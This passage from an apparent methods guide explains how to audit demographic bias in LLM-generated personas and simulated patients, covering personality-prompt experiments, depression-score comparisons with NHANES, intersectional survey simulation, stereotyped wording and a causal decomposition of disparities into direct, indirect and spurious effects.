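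The questionnaire has 24 yes-or-no questions, six of which measure Psychoticism, a trait that psychologists associate with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The researchers changed the answers to give every questionnaire the highest possible Psychoticism score, left the other traits alone and generated new characters. The share of non-binary characters changed as follows:

| Model | Original answers | Psychoticism maximised |
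|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.2% | 88.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 96.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

This experiment compares two populations from the same model whose prompts differ in one respect, so it doesn't need labour statistics or a census. Repeated runs varied by about one or two points, so chance can't explain the jumps in GPT-4o and Claude. Not every extreme score produces these jumps. Maximising Neuroticism raised GPT-4o's non-binary share only to 39.7% and lowered Claude's to 1.4%.

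The researchers know of no study that links high Psychoticism with LGBTQ+ identity. They worry that the models treat such identities as a sign of disorder, and the result is serious enough to justify that concern. But the experiment changed a set of answers at once, so it can't show which ones affected the result. The share of GPT-4o's characters with progressive politics also rose from 35% to 98%, and creative jobs became more common in most models. The models may be reproducing a stereotype of the unconventional artist rather than one of the aggressive or antisocial person.

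The entropy of GPT-4o's gender categories fell from 1.57 bits to 0.63, out of a maximum of 2. With the original answers, the model had divided its characters fairly evenly between men, women and non-binary people but made 99% of them White. An audit should therefore report variety separately for each attribute and prompt, because a model that varies one attribute can still give most characters the same value for another.

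### Newer models

Newer models have replaced those used in the occupation audit and the personality study, and providers have retired some of the versions van der Linden and colleagues tested.

A later audit gives little reason to assume that the problem fades with each release. Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026), in *When LLMs Imagine People*, collected 10,000 profiles from each of 12 models, including the GPT-5 family. They left every attribute open, from name and ethnicity to occupation and hobby, and measured how strongly the attributes go together using Cramér's V:

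V = √[χ² / (n × (k − 1))]

Here χ² measures how far the table of counts is from the counts expected if the two attributes were unrelated, *n* is the number of people, and *k* is the number of categories in the attribute with fewer. If a model writes equal numbers of nurses and engineers, with 90% women among the nurses and 10% among the engineers, V is 0.8. If both jobs are 99% female, V is zero. V measures the link between gender and job but not an excess of women across all jobs, so it complements the percentage-point difference.

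Cao and colleagues rescaled V so that scores above 1 count as very high, then averaged it over 16 pairs of attributes. GPT-4o scored 0.678 and the newer GPT-5 scored 0.950. The four pairs involving gender barely changed, averaging 0.72 in GPT-4o and 0.73 in GPT-5, while the links from names, ethnicity and sexual orientation to other attributes grew much more.

The study's design limits how well these scores measure variety. Each prompt asked for 20 "diverse" people in one reply, and Cao and colleagues removed duplicate profiles before the analysis. Both choices make modal generation harder to detect.

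AP-Bench, the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, tested still newer models with one character per request. Its results include mostly female US chief executives and an all-female set of US engineers, although men hold most of both jobs. Van der Linden and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in Gemini 2.5.

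## Measuring what the model gives to people of stated groups

When the prompt states a person's group, auditors look for disparities in the details the model adds, such as an income, an illness or a personality. Most audits start by comparing averages, but groups with the same average can still differ in how widely their values vary and in which values occur together.

Keough's simulated psychiatric patients allow several of these comparisons, because the models filled in the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire that real Americans have also answered. It scores eight symptoms from 0 to 3 each, for a maximum of 24, and 10 is the usual threshold for treatment. Each prompt stated a race, gender identity, income level and relationship status, and told the model to give statistically likely answers for that combination in the US population. The benchmark is 2005 to 2018 data from NHANES, a federal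 health survey. The survey doesn't identify transgender people, so the NHANES comparisons below use only the cisgender patients, who account for half of the 28,800 replies.

### Errors in level and errors in the gap

The four models together produced these average scores (the simulated mean is the survey mean plus the published error):

| Group | Survey mean | Simulated mean | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
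| White | 2.91 | 7.15 | +4.24 |
| Black | 3.24 | 7.01 | +3.77 |
| Hispanic | 3.15 | 7.11 | +3.96 |
| Asian | 2.16 | 6.08 | +3.92 |
| Men | 2.50 | 6.57 | +4.07 |
| Women | 3.44 | 7.41 | +3.97 |
| Low income | 4.25 | 9.73 | +5.48 |
| Middle income | 3.12 | 6.27 | +3.15 |
| High income | 2.23 | 4.98 | +2.75 |

Every group scores 2.8 to 5.5 points too high. Whether that distorts a gap depends on how much the errors differ:

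simulated gap − real gap = error in first group − error in second group

The errors for women and men almost cancel, so the simulated gap is 0.84 points, close to the real gap of 0.94. The errors for Black and White patients differ by only about half a point, but that is enough to remove the real gap of 0.33 points.

| Gap | Survey | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Black minus White | +0.33 | −0.13 |
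| Hispanic minus White | +0.24 | −0.03 |
| Asian minus White | −0.76 | −1.07 |

The first two simulated gaps are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The sample was large enough to give Keough's test a 99.5% chance of detecting a gap as large as the real one. But the pooled Black–White gap is not representative of any of the four models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini shrank the gap to about +0.21, while Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.7 reversed it, to −0.39 and −0.56. Keough therefore concludes that the models fail to reproduce the disparity, not that they generally reverse it.

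Errors that grow with the score don't cancel when one group's score is subtracted from another's. The real gap between low- and high-income adults is 2.02 points and the simulated one is 4.75, as if the models had multiplied every score by about 2.3. But that multiplier doesn't fit the middle-income group. It would give a gap of 2.58 points between low and middle incomes, rather than the simulated 3.46, and a gap of 2.04 between middle and high incomes, rather than the simulated 1.29.

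Adding the same error to every score can change the gap between two groups in the share of people above a threshold. In an invented example, test scores are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 4, and the two groups average 10 and 11. About 4.0% of the first group and 6.7% of the second score above 17, a gap of 2.7 points. If a model adds 4 to every score, the averages still differ by one point, but the shares rise to 22.7% and 30.9%, and the gap about triples to 8.2 points.

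The same reasoning applies to faults in the benchmark. Interviewers asked the NHANES questions aloud, and people may admit to fewer symptoms that way than on paper. If this lowers every group's score equally, it inflates the level errors but does not affect the comparison of gaps. If one group underreports more than another, it distorts both.

### Matching the benchmark to the whole prompt

Part of the low-income error arises because the prompts and the benchmark defined the group differently. The prompts described patients earning under $35,000 and enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The benchmark included adults based on their income relative to the poverty line, regardless of insurance. Some people qualify for Medicaid through disability, and among adults earning under $35,000, those enrolled score 1.82 points higher than those not enrolled.

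When Keough applied both conditions to the survey, the benchmark rose from 4.25 to 5.52 and the error fell from 5.48 to 4.21. The new error is about the same as the one for White patients, so low-income patients no longer stand out as the group with the largest error, though their error is still larger than those for middle- and high-income patients. If the high-income benchmark stays the same, the ratio of the model's income gap to the real gap also falls, from 2.4 to 1.4. An auditor should match the benchmark to every fact in the prompt, not just the attribute under study.

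The size of the level error also depends on the benchmark's year and setting. NHANES scores were higher in 2021–2023, partly because respondents now answered on a computer, and using those scores cuts each error by 0.86 to 1.28 points. The prompts describe patients taking a screening test, and people who visit a doctor score higher than people at home. Using Keough's reconstruction of an ordinary primary-care caseload as the benchmark reduces the average error from 4.01 points to between 1.35 and 2.41. The national survey is still the natural benchmark, since the model was prompted for likely symptoms in the US population, but the size of the error is much less certain than its direction.

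### Plausible patients in an implausible population

Of the simulated patients, 18.2% reach the treatment threshold, compared with 7.5% of adults in the survey. Another 55.3% of simulated patients score between 5 and 9, compared with 15.4% of surveyed adults, most of whom (77.1%) score 4 or less. About one surveyed adult in 170 scores 20 or more, but none of the 14,400 simulated patients does. A clinic that used the simulated patients for planning would expect too many mild cases and no severe ones.

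The share of patients above the threshold can be nearly right even when the distribution of scores is badly wrong. DeepSeek-V3 put 9.4% of its patients above the threshold, the closest of the four models to the real figure. But 86.9% of its patients scored between 5 and 9, and its average score was 4.8 points too high.

Reading the cases one at a time would not reveal any of this. Keough applied a rule from the standard diagnostic manual, under which a patient who reaches the threshold should score at least 2 for either low mood or loss of interest. Of all 28,800 replies, including those for transgender patients, 9,590 reached the threshold, and only 2.7% of these broke the rule. If the models had kept each total but assigned the symptoms independently, about 10.4% would have broken it. GLM-4.7 did no better than chance on this test. Keough didn't ask clinicians to review the cases, so this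 one arithmetical check is the only evidence that they are plausible.

The two results are compatible because a case check and a population check measure different things. A patient who scores 7 is unremarkable, since many real people do. The mistake is that more than half the patients look like this one, and even a perfect case reviewer would miss it because no single file contains that information.

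Comparing the spread of scores also needs care, even between simulated groups, because scores near the bottom of a scale have little room to vary. In Keough's data, low-income patients had the most variable raw scores, but high-income patients scored closer to the bottom of the scale. Among groups with similar averages, the standard deviation was 0.38 points lower for low-income patients than for high-income ones, the opposite of the raw difference.

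Spread also affects standardised gaps such as Cohen's *d*, which divides a difference in means by a standard deviation. DeepSeek-V3's scores have a standard deviation of 1.65, compared with 3.94 in the population, so a one-point gap gives a *d* of 0.61 using the model's standard deviation and 0.25 using the population's. Using the population's prevents the model's narrow spread from making a gap look larger. It can also change which group has the largest error. In population standard deviations, the error is largest for Asian patients (1.30), not low-income patients (1.12).

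### Covariates that go together differently

An overall score can hide gaps that point in opposite directions. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) compares the gender gap in the emotionality that models attribute to people with the gap among real people. For HyperCLOVA X, a Korean model, the gap was 0.16 standard deviations, compared with 0.41 among Koreans. The model portrayed women as more sentimental than men (+0.26) but slightly *less* fearful (−0.11), so its smaller overall gap is not just a weaker version of the human pattern.

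Associations between covariates can differ even when the averages match. Keough calculated the 28 correlations between pairs of depression symptoms within each group, then measured how far apart two groups were:

distance = √[2 × Σ(r₁ − r₂)²]

The sum is over the 28 pairs, and r₁ and r₂ are a pair's correlations in the first and second groups. A distance of 0.80 means a typical difference of about 0.11 per correlation, and a distance of 0.20 means about 0.03. Because correlations can change with severity, Keough compared patients with similar total scores.

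The distance was 0.80 between low- and high-income patients and 0.41 to 0.54 between transgender and cisgender patients. It was 0.17 to 0.21 between White patients and other racial groups, not far above the roughly 0.15 that could arise by chance. The differences for income and transgender identity are large enough to matter when correcting the data, because subtracting a fixed number of points from each group's total would fix the averages but leave the symptoms combined in the wrong way. The matrices don't support a more detailed reading, and Keough draws no clinical conclusions from any particular pair of symptoms.

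### People with several stated attributes

An auditor can predict a low-income transgender patient's score by adding the separate effects of low income and of being transgender only if the gender gap is the same at every income. In Keough's data, the gap varied with income. At high incomes, cisgender men scored 0.46 points above the additive prediction and transgender women scored 0.39 points below it, so the gap between them was narrower than the separate effects implied. At middle incomes, the gap was wider than those effects implied.

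These departures are small. An additive model with separate effects for each generator explained about 95% of the variation between average scores, and adding combinations of attributes raised that by about one percentage point. The departures didn't grow with the number of disadvantaged characteristics. Most of the evidence for them came from GLM-4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash, and it disappeared when Keough assumed that all four models shared the same demographic effects. An auditor should therefore test combinations separately for each model.

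The models may also ignore some attributes. In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) asked eight models how 1,000 people with one, two or three stated attributes would answer questions from 15 rounds of a Pew Research Center survey. They compared the results with the answers of every real subgroup of at least 20 respondents.

Their test uses the models' errors to infer which facts about a group a model took into account. Suppose that, on a question with three possible answers, a model's percentages for Black respondents are off by (+10, −10, 0) points and those for Republicans by (0, +10, −10). If the model used both race and party when answering for Black Republicans, its errors for them should resemble the sum, (+10, 0, −10). If those errors are (+9, −8, −1) instead, they point in almost the same direction as the errors for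 Black respondents. Their cosine similarity is 0.99 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.59 for the sum, so the model has apparently answered as it would for Black respondents in general and ignored party.

With two attributes, the errors matched a single attribute better than the sum in 75% to 82% of cases, depending on the model. Some of these matches are due to chance, because the better of two single attributes will often fit better than the sum by luck. In artificial data built from GPT-4o-mini's errors, a single attribute matched better 40.3% of the time when both attributes affected the errors, and 84.3% when only one did. GPT-4o-mini's actual figure was 78.4%, about 87% of the way from the lower figure to the higher. With three attributes, the full sum matched best in no more than 10% of cases.

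For real groups, by contrast, adding the separate effects of two attributes predicted opinions almost perfectly. Real groups also became more distinctive with each added attribute, while simulated groups barely became more accurate. Newer models do not seem to fix the problem. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had rates of 79.1% and 77.8%, although each was included in only two survey rounds. The pattern also held when models answered as one person at a time and when they were prompted to combine both identities.

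Which attribute won had little to do with which mattered more in reality. Averaged over five models, race won 9.5 percentage points less often than it should have and religion 5 points less often, while gender won 12.5 points more often. In GPT-4o-mini, Black, Hispanic and Asian identities won about 20 points less often than they should have, and White identity won 16 points more often.

This could help explain why the racial gaps disappeared in Keough's data, since every prompt in that study stated three other attributes alongside race. Neither study tests this explanation, but an auditor could by comparing the racial gap when the prompt states only race with the gap when it also states income and gender.

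Models can also mention an attribute without using it. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, describe a man born in the 1970s with a mid-level education who agreed that university matters more for boys than for girls. A model answering as him mentioned his sex, birth decade and education, then strongly disagreed. For half of the questions they tested, models generated opinions on only one side, whatever the person's demographics.

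### What the coded fields miss

A model can give two characters the same age, degree and salary but describe them very differently, which an auditor who records only job titles would miss. *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (2024) measured agency, or how far a text presents someone as taking charge, in generated biographies, professor reviews and reference letters. Texts about people from both a gender and a racial minority group, such as Black women, consistently showed less agency. The difference was larger for combinations of race and gender than for either alone.

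Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Tale of Two Identities*, compared generated people with real ones. They asked 126 Americans six open questions, such as "Please describe yourself", and put the same questions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5. Each model answered as a person of the same race as each participant, using four versions of the prompt that ranged from race alone to a full profile with age, sex, occupation, birthplace and relationship status. This produced 1,512 personas and 9,072 generated answers, which were compared with 756 human answers.

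To find the words that set each group apart, they calculated for each word

z = (log-odds in the group's texts − log-odds in White personas' texts) / standard error

and counted a word as distinctive when *z* was above 1.96 or below −1.96. If "heritage" appeared 120 times in 100,000 words about Hispanic personas and 20 times in 100,000 about White ones (invented counts), *z* would be about 7.4. The threshold is lenient for a whole vocabulary, since in a test of 5,000 words about 250 could pass by chance, so the strongest words deserve the most weight.

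Those words were heavily racial. The distinctive words for Black personas included "resilience", "justice", "jazz" and "Atlanta", those for Hispanic personas included "abuela", "salsa" and "roots", and those for Asian personas included "immigrant", "heritage" and "kimchi". In the human answers, the distinctive words for Black participants included "skills", "career" and "analytical". The generated texts repeatedly referred to race even when the prompt supplied a full profile. One persona, an engineering manager, described her resilience as the only woman of colour in the room. The real woman the profile was based on wrote about her five children, her volunteering and her poor health.

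The study's design exaggerates the contrast between the model's texts and people's, because the prompts stated a race and the survey question didn't. Lutz and colleagues found that names produce fewer marked words than explicit labels, which suggests that stating the race matters. But the White personas also had a racial label, and their distinctive words were mostly ordinary, such as "hiking", "kids" and "town". The label alone therefore can't explain the emphasis on heritage and hardship in the other groups' texts.

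A check for negative language would miss these stereotypes because the texts are flattering. On a scale from −1 to 1, one sentiment program scored the generated Hispanic personas at 0.94 and the Hispanic participants' texts at 0.74. For White people, the scores were 0.91 and 0.81. The generated texts were more positive for both groups, but the difference was twice as large for Hispanic people.

This could also explain why racial stereotypes are strong in text while Keough's racial differences in symptoms are small. Keough suggests that racial bias may lie more in the words and stories than in the relationships between questionnaire answers, but leaves the question open. An audit that uses only text or only questionnaires could easily miss the bias.

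### Are some groups written as too uniform?

A group can also be harmed when a model's texts about it are too similar. Lee, Montgomery and Lai, in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, found that ChatGPT's texts about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans resembled one another more than its texts about White Americans did. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues likewise report less variety in generated personas than in human answers, with diversity scores of 1.62 to 1.71 for the models and 1.91 for people. Their formula averages the distance between pairs of texts and can't give values much above 1 for a sample this large, so the published scores are probably twice the correct values, though this wouldn't affect the ranking.

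Both studies depend on how one measures similarity. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used an encoder, a separate model that turns each text into a list of numbers. *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that encoders may have added biases of their own to earlier results. It had GPT-4 give one-word or short answers instead, which need no encoder, and found the effect brittle. The measure is the chance that two randomly chosen answers differ:

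1 − Σp²

Here *p* is each distinct answer's share of the total. If 90% of a group's answers are "church" and 10% are "work", the result is 0.18, while four equally common answers give 0.75. The measure is easy to apply to coded fields such as occupation or hobby.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that models spread a group's opinions more evenly over the possible answers than real members did, making the group appear more divided than it was. But their models estimated how 1,000 people would divide, whereas the other studies collected separate texts. A model can estimate that a group's members disagree and still write the same character every time. The evidence supports checking for uniformity in each audit, but not a general claim that models portray minorities as more alike.

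### Starting from the illness

Medical researchers often reverse the design by stating an illness and leaving the patient's demographics open. Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, had GPT-4 write 1,000 patient descriptions for each of 18 conditions by running each of ten prompts 100 times. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that is more common among women and people of African ancestry, 966 of the patients were Black, 835 were female and 810 were both. If race and sex were unrelated in these cases, about 807 would have been both, so the model applied the two stereotypes almost independently.

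These figures give the share of patients who are Black, not the rate of illness among Black people. Converting one into the other requires the makeup of the population:

relative rate = (Black patients / White patients) ÷ (Black population / White population)

If 60% of an illness's patients are Black and 30% are White, in a population that is 12% Black and 60% White, the rate among Black people is (60/30) ÷ (12/60), or 10 times the rate among White people. A generator that made 90% of the patients Black and 8% White would imply a rate 56 times as high. But this calculation takes the population shares from real data and assumes that the model's answers fit one joint distribution. Stating the race in the prompt and letting the model generate the illness would measure the model's rate directly.

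Later models did no better on the same 18 conditions. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 36,000 cases from o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models that reason before answering. Black patients were overrepresented by a median of 44 percentage points for o3-mini and 31 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15 for GPT-4. The wording of the cases varied a great deal, so varied text doesn't guarantee a varied population. In a sample of 20 cases, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included which groups have a disease more often but never how much more often. This is consistent with the model picking a typical patient, but 20 cases are too few to establish the cause. Both models are now old, and the comparison with GPT-4 relies on the earlier published results.

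Whether a model generates too many men or too many women depends on the disease. In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, 90% of the heart failure patients GPT-4 generated were men, compared with about half of real patients. GPT-4o was only partly better. It generated too many men for 73% of the heart conditions and too many women for the rest. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* found that three Chinese models generated patients who were too often male, highly educated and well paid, but also too often uninsured.

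Counting the diseases with a statistically significant error is a poor way to rank models by bias. In *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*, a study of synthetic health records, two small models seemed less biased mainly because many of their records were invalid. The test had fewer usable records, so it was less likely to detect an error of any given size.

Instructions didn't reliably correct GPT-4 either. When Zack and colleagues asked it to consider how common each disease is in each group, the demographics of the patients it generated hardly changed. When they asked it to avoid bias, it generated too many women and Black patients for every disease.

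## Splitting a gap into direct, indirect and spurious effects

A gap in marijuana use can come from different habits among otherwise similar characters or from differences in age and education, and its size doesn't show which.

Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, illustrate the difficulty with a simplified model of university admissions. An applicant's chance of admission is 10%, plus α for men and plus β for anyone who applies to a science department. Men's probability of choosing science exceeds women's by λ. The gap between men and women is then

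gap = α + λβ

A gap of 14 points could come entirely from the admissions office (α = 0.14 and λ = 0) or entirely from the choice of department (α = 0, λ = 0.2 and β = 0.7). An auditor who sees only the gap cannot tell which is true, however many applicants there are.

### The standard fairness model

Plečko divides the gap with the help of a diagram called the standard fairness model. It sorts the variables into the protected attribute X, the confounders Z, the mediators W and the outcome Y, and connects X with Y by three kinds of route:

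| Route | In the marijuana example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y | Race affects marijuana use other than through education or income | Direct |
| X → W → Y | Race affects education and income, which affect marijuana use | Indirect |
| X ↔ Z → Y | The groups differ in age and sex, which affect marijuana use | Spurious |

The double-headed arrow means that X and Z are associated but X does not cause Z. Age can also affect education, and any influence it has through education counts as spurious too. *Fair Enough?* (2023) explains that direct and indirect effects are responses to a change in the protected attribute, while spurious effects come from variables that lie causally before it. Calling an effect spurious doesn't mean that the disparity is false.

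An arrow means that one variable may or may not affect another, so the assumptions lie in the missing arrows, as Plečko and Bareinboim point out. In the marijuana example, the diagram has no arrow from race to age or from marijuana use to education, and no hidden common cause links the groups of variables. The diagram leaves open how variables within a group affect one another, so the auditor does not have to decide whether age affects sex or education affects income.

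### The three effects in notation

Call the majority group 0 and the minority group 1. Let Y(a, W(b)) be the outcome a person would have if their race were *a* but their education and income were what they would have been under race *b*. The three effects are

direct = E[Y(1, W(0)) | X = 0] − E[Y(0, W(0)) | X = 0]

indirect = E[Y(1, W(1)) | X = 0] − E[Y(1, W(0)) | X = 0]

spurious = E[Y(1, W(1)) | X = 1] − E[Y(1, W(1)) | X = 0]

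E stands for an average over the group given after the bar. The direct effect is the change in the majority's average outcome if their race changed but their education and income did not. The indirect effect is the further change if their education and income also changed in response. The spurious effect is the difference in average outcome between the actual minority and this hypothetical majority, which differ only in confounders such as age. Adding the three effects cancels the middle terms and leaves the gap, which is the minority's actual average minus the majority's.

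Published formulas define the indirect and spurious effects in the opposite direction, from minority to majority, and so have minus signs:

gap = x-DE − x-IE − x-SE

The "x-" means the effects apply to a particular group, not the whole population. Plečko reverses the last two signs when reporting results, which gives the three effects defined above. A positive effect then always raises the minority's average relative to the majority's.

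Two of the averages in these definitions are the groups' observed averages, but the other two describe people who do not exist. Under the assumptions of the standard fairness model, Plečko proves that an auditor can calculate all of them from ordinary conditional distributions:

M(a, b, c) = Σ P(y | a, z, w) × P(w | b, z) × P(z | c)

The sum covers every combination of confounders *z* and mediators *w*. Each factor has its own value of race: *a* determines whose outcome probabilities enter the sum, *b* whose education and income, and *c* whose age and sex. The direct effect is M(1, 0, 0) − M(0, 0, 0), the indirect effect is M(1, 1, 0) − M(1, 0, 0), and the spurious effect is M(1, 1, 1) − M(1, 1, 0). (In Plečko's full version, each factor can also come from either the real world or the generator.)

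### A worked example

The invented population below has one confounder, age, and one mediator, education. Among the majority, 30% are young and 40% have a degree. Among the minority, 50% are young and 30% have a degree. Within each group, the share with a degree is the same at every age. The probability of using marijuana is 0.10, plus 0.10 for young people, minus 0.05 for people with a degree and minus 0.04 for members of the minority.

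| Age and education | Share of majority | Share of minority | Use in majority | Use in minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, no degree | 18% | 35% | 20% | 16% |
| Young, degree | 12% | 15% | 15% | 11% |
| Older, no degree | 42% | 35% | 10% | 6% |
| Older, degree | 28% | 15% | 5% | 1% |

Weighting each group's rates by its own shares gives 11.0% for the majority and 9.5% for the minority, a gap of −1.5 points. To find M(1, 0, 0), the auditor combines the minority's rates with the majority's shares:

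0.18 × 16% + 0.12 × 11% + 0.42 × 6% + 0.28 × 1% = 7.0%

The decomposition changes one factor at a time:

| Outcome probabilities from | Degrees from | Ages from | Average use | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Majority | Majority | 11.0% | |
| Minority | Majority | Majority | 7.0% | −4.0 (direct) |
| Minority | Minority | Majority | 7.5% | +0.5 (indirect) |
| Minority | Minority | Minority | 9.5% | +2.0 (spurious) |

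The minority's lower share of graduates adds half a point, and its larger share of young people adds two. Together they offset more than half of the direct effect. So a generator with no overall gap could still have large effects that cancel out.

The split also depends on the role the auditor gives each variable. Plečko and Bareinboim list zip code as a possible confounder, but an auditor who believes that race affects where people live would call it a mediator. If age were a mediator in this example, the indirect effect would be +2.5 points and the spurious effect zero. Leaving education out of the analysis would change the direct effect from −4.0 to −3.5 points, because "direct" means only that the effect doesn't pass through a recorded mediator.

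The order in which the factors change makes no difference here, because each characteristic adds or subtracts a fixed amount. If the four-point reduction applied only to minority members without a degree, the order would matter. Changing the outcome probabilities first would give a direct effect of −2.4 points and an indirect effect of +0.1, while changing the degrees first would give −2.8 and +0.5. Plečko's definitions fix the order by convention, so analyses that follow them are comparable. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026), a study of models that score résumés, splits the indirect effect between job qualifications and cues such as names and addresses. This split also depends on the order, so the study averages the results of the two possible orders.

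### When the formula holds

The formula requires that the recorded variables have no hidden common causes. Suppose parents' wealth affects both education and marijuana use, but the survey does not record it. Graduates and non-graduates of the same race and age would also differ in their parents' wealth, and the formula would attribute some of the influence of that wealth to education. The estimate of the direct effect would be wrong too, because it depends on comparing people with the same education.

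The proof also relies on the assumption that, among people of the same race and age, the education a person would have had as a member of the majority is unrelated to whether that person would use marijuana as a member of the minority with some given education. Neither a survey nor an experiment can check this directly, because no one can be observed as a member of both groups.

Finally, the groups have to overlap. The 7.0% figure uses the marijuana rate of older minority graduates, so the data must include such people. If the generator never produced any, the auditor would have to guess this rate from other characters. Modal generation makes such omissions more likely.

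### The doubly robust estimator

The example has only four combinations of age and education, few enough for a table. In Plečko's drug-use data, sex, education and income alone make 84 combinations, and adding age multiplies that number. Many combinations contain few people or none, so Plečko fits models that also use data from similar people.

Two of these models concern the outcome. One predicts μ(x, z, w), the average outcome for people of race *x* with confounders *z* and mediators *w*. The other averages those predictions over the education and income of people in a given racial group who have the same confounders. The remaining models estimate *propensities*, the probabilities that a person belongs to each racial group given their confounders, with or without their mediators.

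Outcome predictions alone would be enough to calculate the effects. However, flexible machine-learning methods make systematic errors that pass straight into the estimated effect and can shrink slowly as the sample grows. The estimator therefore adds a correction based on the errors the outcome model makes. For M(1, 0, 0), Plečko's general formula reduces to

[Σ μ(1, z, w) over majority rows + Σ odds × (y − μ(1, z, w)) over minority rows] / n₀

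Here n₀ is the number of majority rows, and the odds are P(0 | z, w) / P(1 | z, w). The first sum estimates the majority's outcomes under the minority's outcome probabilities. The second measures the error in such predictions for actual minority members, with more weight on those whose age and education are more typical of the majority. If the two groups are equal in size, an older minority graduate gets a weight of 0.28/0.15, or 1.87, and a young minority non-graduate gets 0.18/0.35, or 0.51.

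The next table shows what happens in a large sample when one or both models are wrong. The bad outcome model predicts 9.5% for every minority member, and the bad propensity model gives everyone a weight of 1.

| Outcome model | Propensity model | Prediction + correction | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 7.0% + 0 | −4.0 points |
| Wrong | Right | 9.5% − 2.5 | −4.0 points |
| Right | Wrong | 7.0% + 0 | −4.0 points |
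| Wrong | Wrong | 9.5% + 0 | −1.5 points |

The estimator is *doubly robust*, which means it is consistent (it approaches the true value as the sample grows) if either the outcome models or the propensities are correct. This is because a correct outcome model has errors that average zero under any weights, while correct propensities let the correction remove the outcome model's mistake. In this example, when both are wrong, the estimated direct effect equals the raw gap.

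Plečko fits all these models by gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, and uses *cross-fitting* to limit overfitting. In cross-fitting, as Yu and colleagues describe it, the auditor divides the data into parts and predicts each part with models fitted to the others, so no row influences the model that predicts it.

Double robustness does not protect against hidden common causes, incorrect roles or errors by the annotator. Weak overlap also makes the estimate unstable. If only one in a hundred people with a particular combination of characteristics is in the minority, that person has a weight of 99, so a single unusual story can move the result.

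### What the prompt fixes and what the model writes

With generated data, a causal interpretation is better supported for facts stated in the prompt than for facts the model writes. If the prompt states race, age, sex, education and income, and the model generates only marijuana use, the auditor could send every survey row twice, changing only the racial label. Any difference beyond sampling error would be an effect of the label. The average difference over the majority's rows would estimate the direct effect in the model's output without estimating propensities or fitting an outcome model.

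Plečko used each sampled row with its recorded race, which requires fewer model calls but makes the estimator necessary. Hidden common causes such as parents' wealth still can't distort the generator's outcome probabilities at this stage, because the model receives only the facts in the prompt. But they can distort the indirect effect, which also depends on how race affects education among real people.

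When the model also writes each person's education and income, swapping the racial label is still an experiment. It measures the label's total effect for people of a given age and sex. Splitting that effect into direct and indirect parts requires further assumptions, because the model writes the person's education and marijuana use in the same story, and both may depend on something the auditor did not code.

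Suppose a model makes half of its characters cautious and half carefree. It gives degrees to 60% of the cautious characters and 20% of the carefree ones. Regardless of education, it makes 5% of the cautious characters and 25% of the carefree ones marijuana users. Then 10% of graduates and 18% of non-graduates will be users. If one racial group had fewer graduates, the decomposition would show an indirect effect through education, even though education had no effect on marijuana use.

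When the model generates every attribute, including race and age, the auditor varies none of them, so all three effects depend on the assumed causal order. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* explicitly assumes that, for a fixed model, prompt and sampling settings, the coded attributes follow the causal model the auditor has drawn. The paper also distinguishes requests that follow the causal order from those that don't. Asking for a salary given sex and age can have a causal interpretation under the standard fairness model. Asking for a person's sex given their education, job and salary is purely predictive, because these don't cause a person's sex. A model that generates a whole person at once may do some of both, for example by generating a job first and then a name and race to fit it.

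An auditor can partly check the assumed order by stating each character's education in the prompt. If characters with a stated degree use marijuana at a different rate from similar characters whose degree the model wrote, the simple causal account is wrong. If the rates match, the account may still be wrong, because the model could treat a stated degree as a clue that the character is cautious.

### Is a direct effect more than an adjusted difference?

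A racial label can also be a clue to something the prompt leaves out, such as where a person lives. Suppose that, among real people of the same age and education, marijuana use depends only on the state they live in. The rate is 15% in some states and 5% in the rest. If 60% of the majority and 20% of the minority live in the high-use states, the majority's rate is 11% and the minority's is 7%. A generator that reproduced these figures exactly would give a rate four percentage points lower when the auditor changed the label from majority to minority, as long as the prompt didn't mention the state.

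The race label does cause the change in the output here, but the experiment doesn't show that race directly affects marijuana use, either in the world or in the model's representation of society. The model may have learned only that race predicts use when the state is unknown. Adding the state to the prompt would test this. If the apparent direct effect then disappeared, it would have been a difference left over from incomplete adjustment.

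The direct effect measures how the label changes the output when the prompt fixes the other facts about a person. If the model writes those facts itself, the direct effect is only an adjusted difference with an assumed causal order. The label's effect can still matter to users, because the model describes people differently when the prompts differ only in race.

### Can race be a cause?

The direct effect of race also requires us to imagine changing a person's race while leaving their education and income as they are. Some scholars doubt that this makes sense, and their objection would apply even with perfect data.

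In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland argued that attributes can't be causes, because a person whose attribute changed would no longer be the same person. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, thinks the problem lies elsewhere. Researchers can get around the practical difficulty of changing someone's race, for example by putting different names on identical applications. According to Kohler-Hausmann, such a test measures the effect of race only if race consists of its signs, such as skin colour or a name. On the constructivist view, racial categories are the product of a history that includes slavery, immigration law and segregated housing and schools. Signs of race also shape how people interpret everything else about a person, so changing the name on an application also changes how people read the rest of it.

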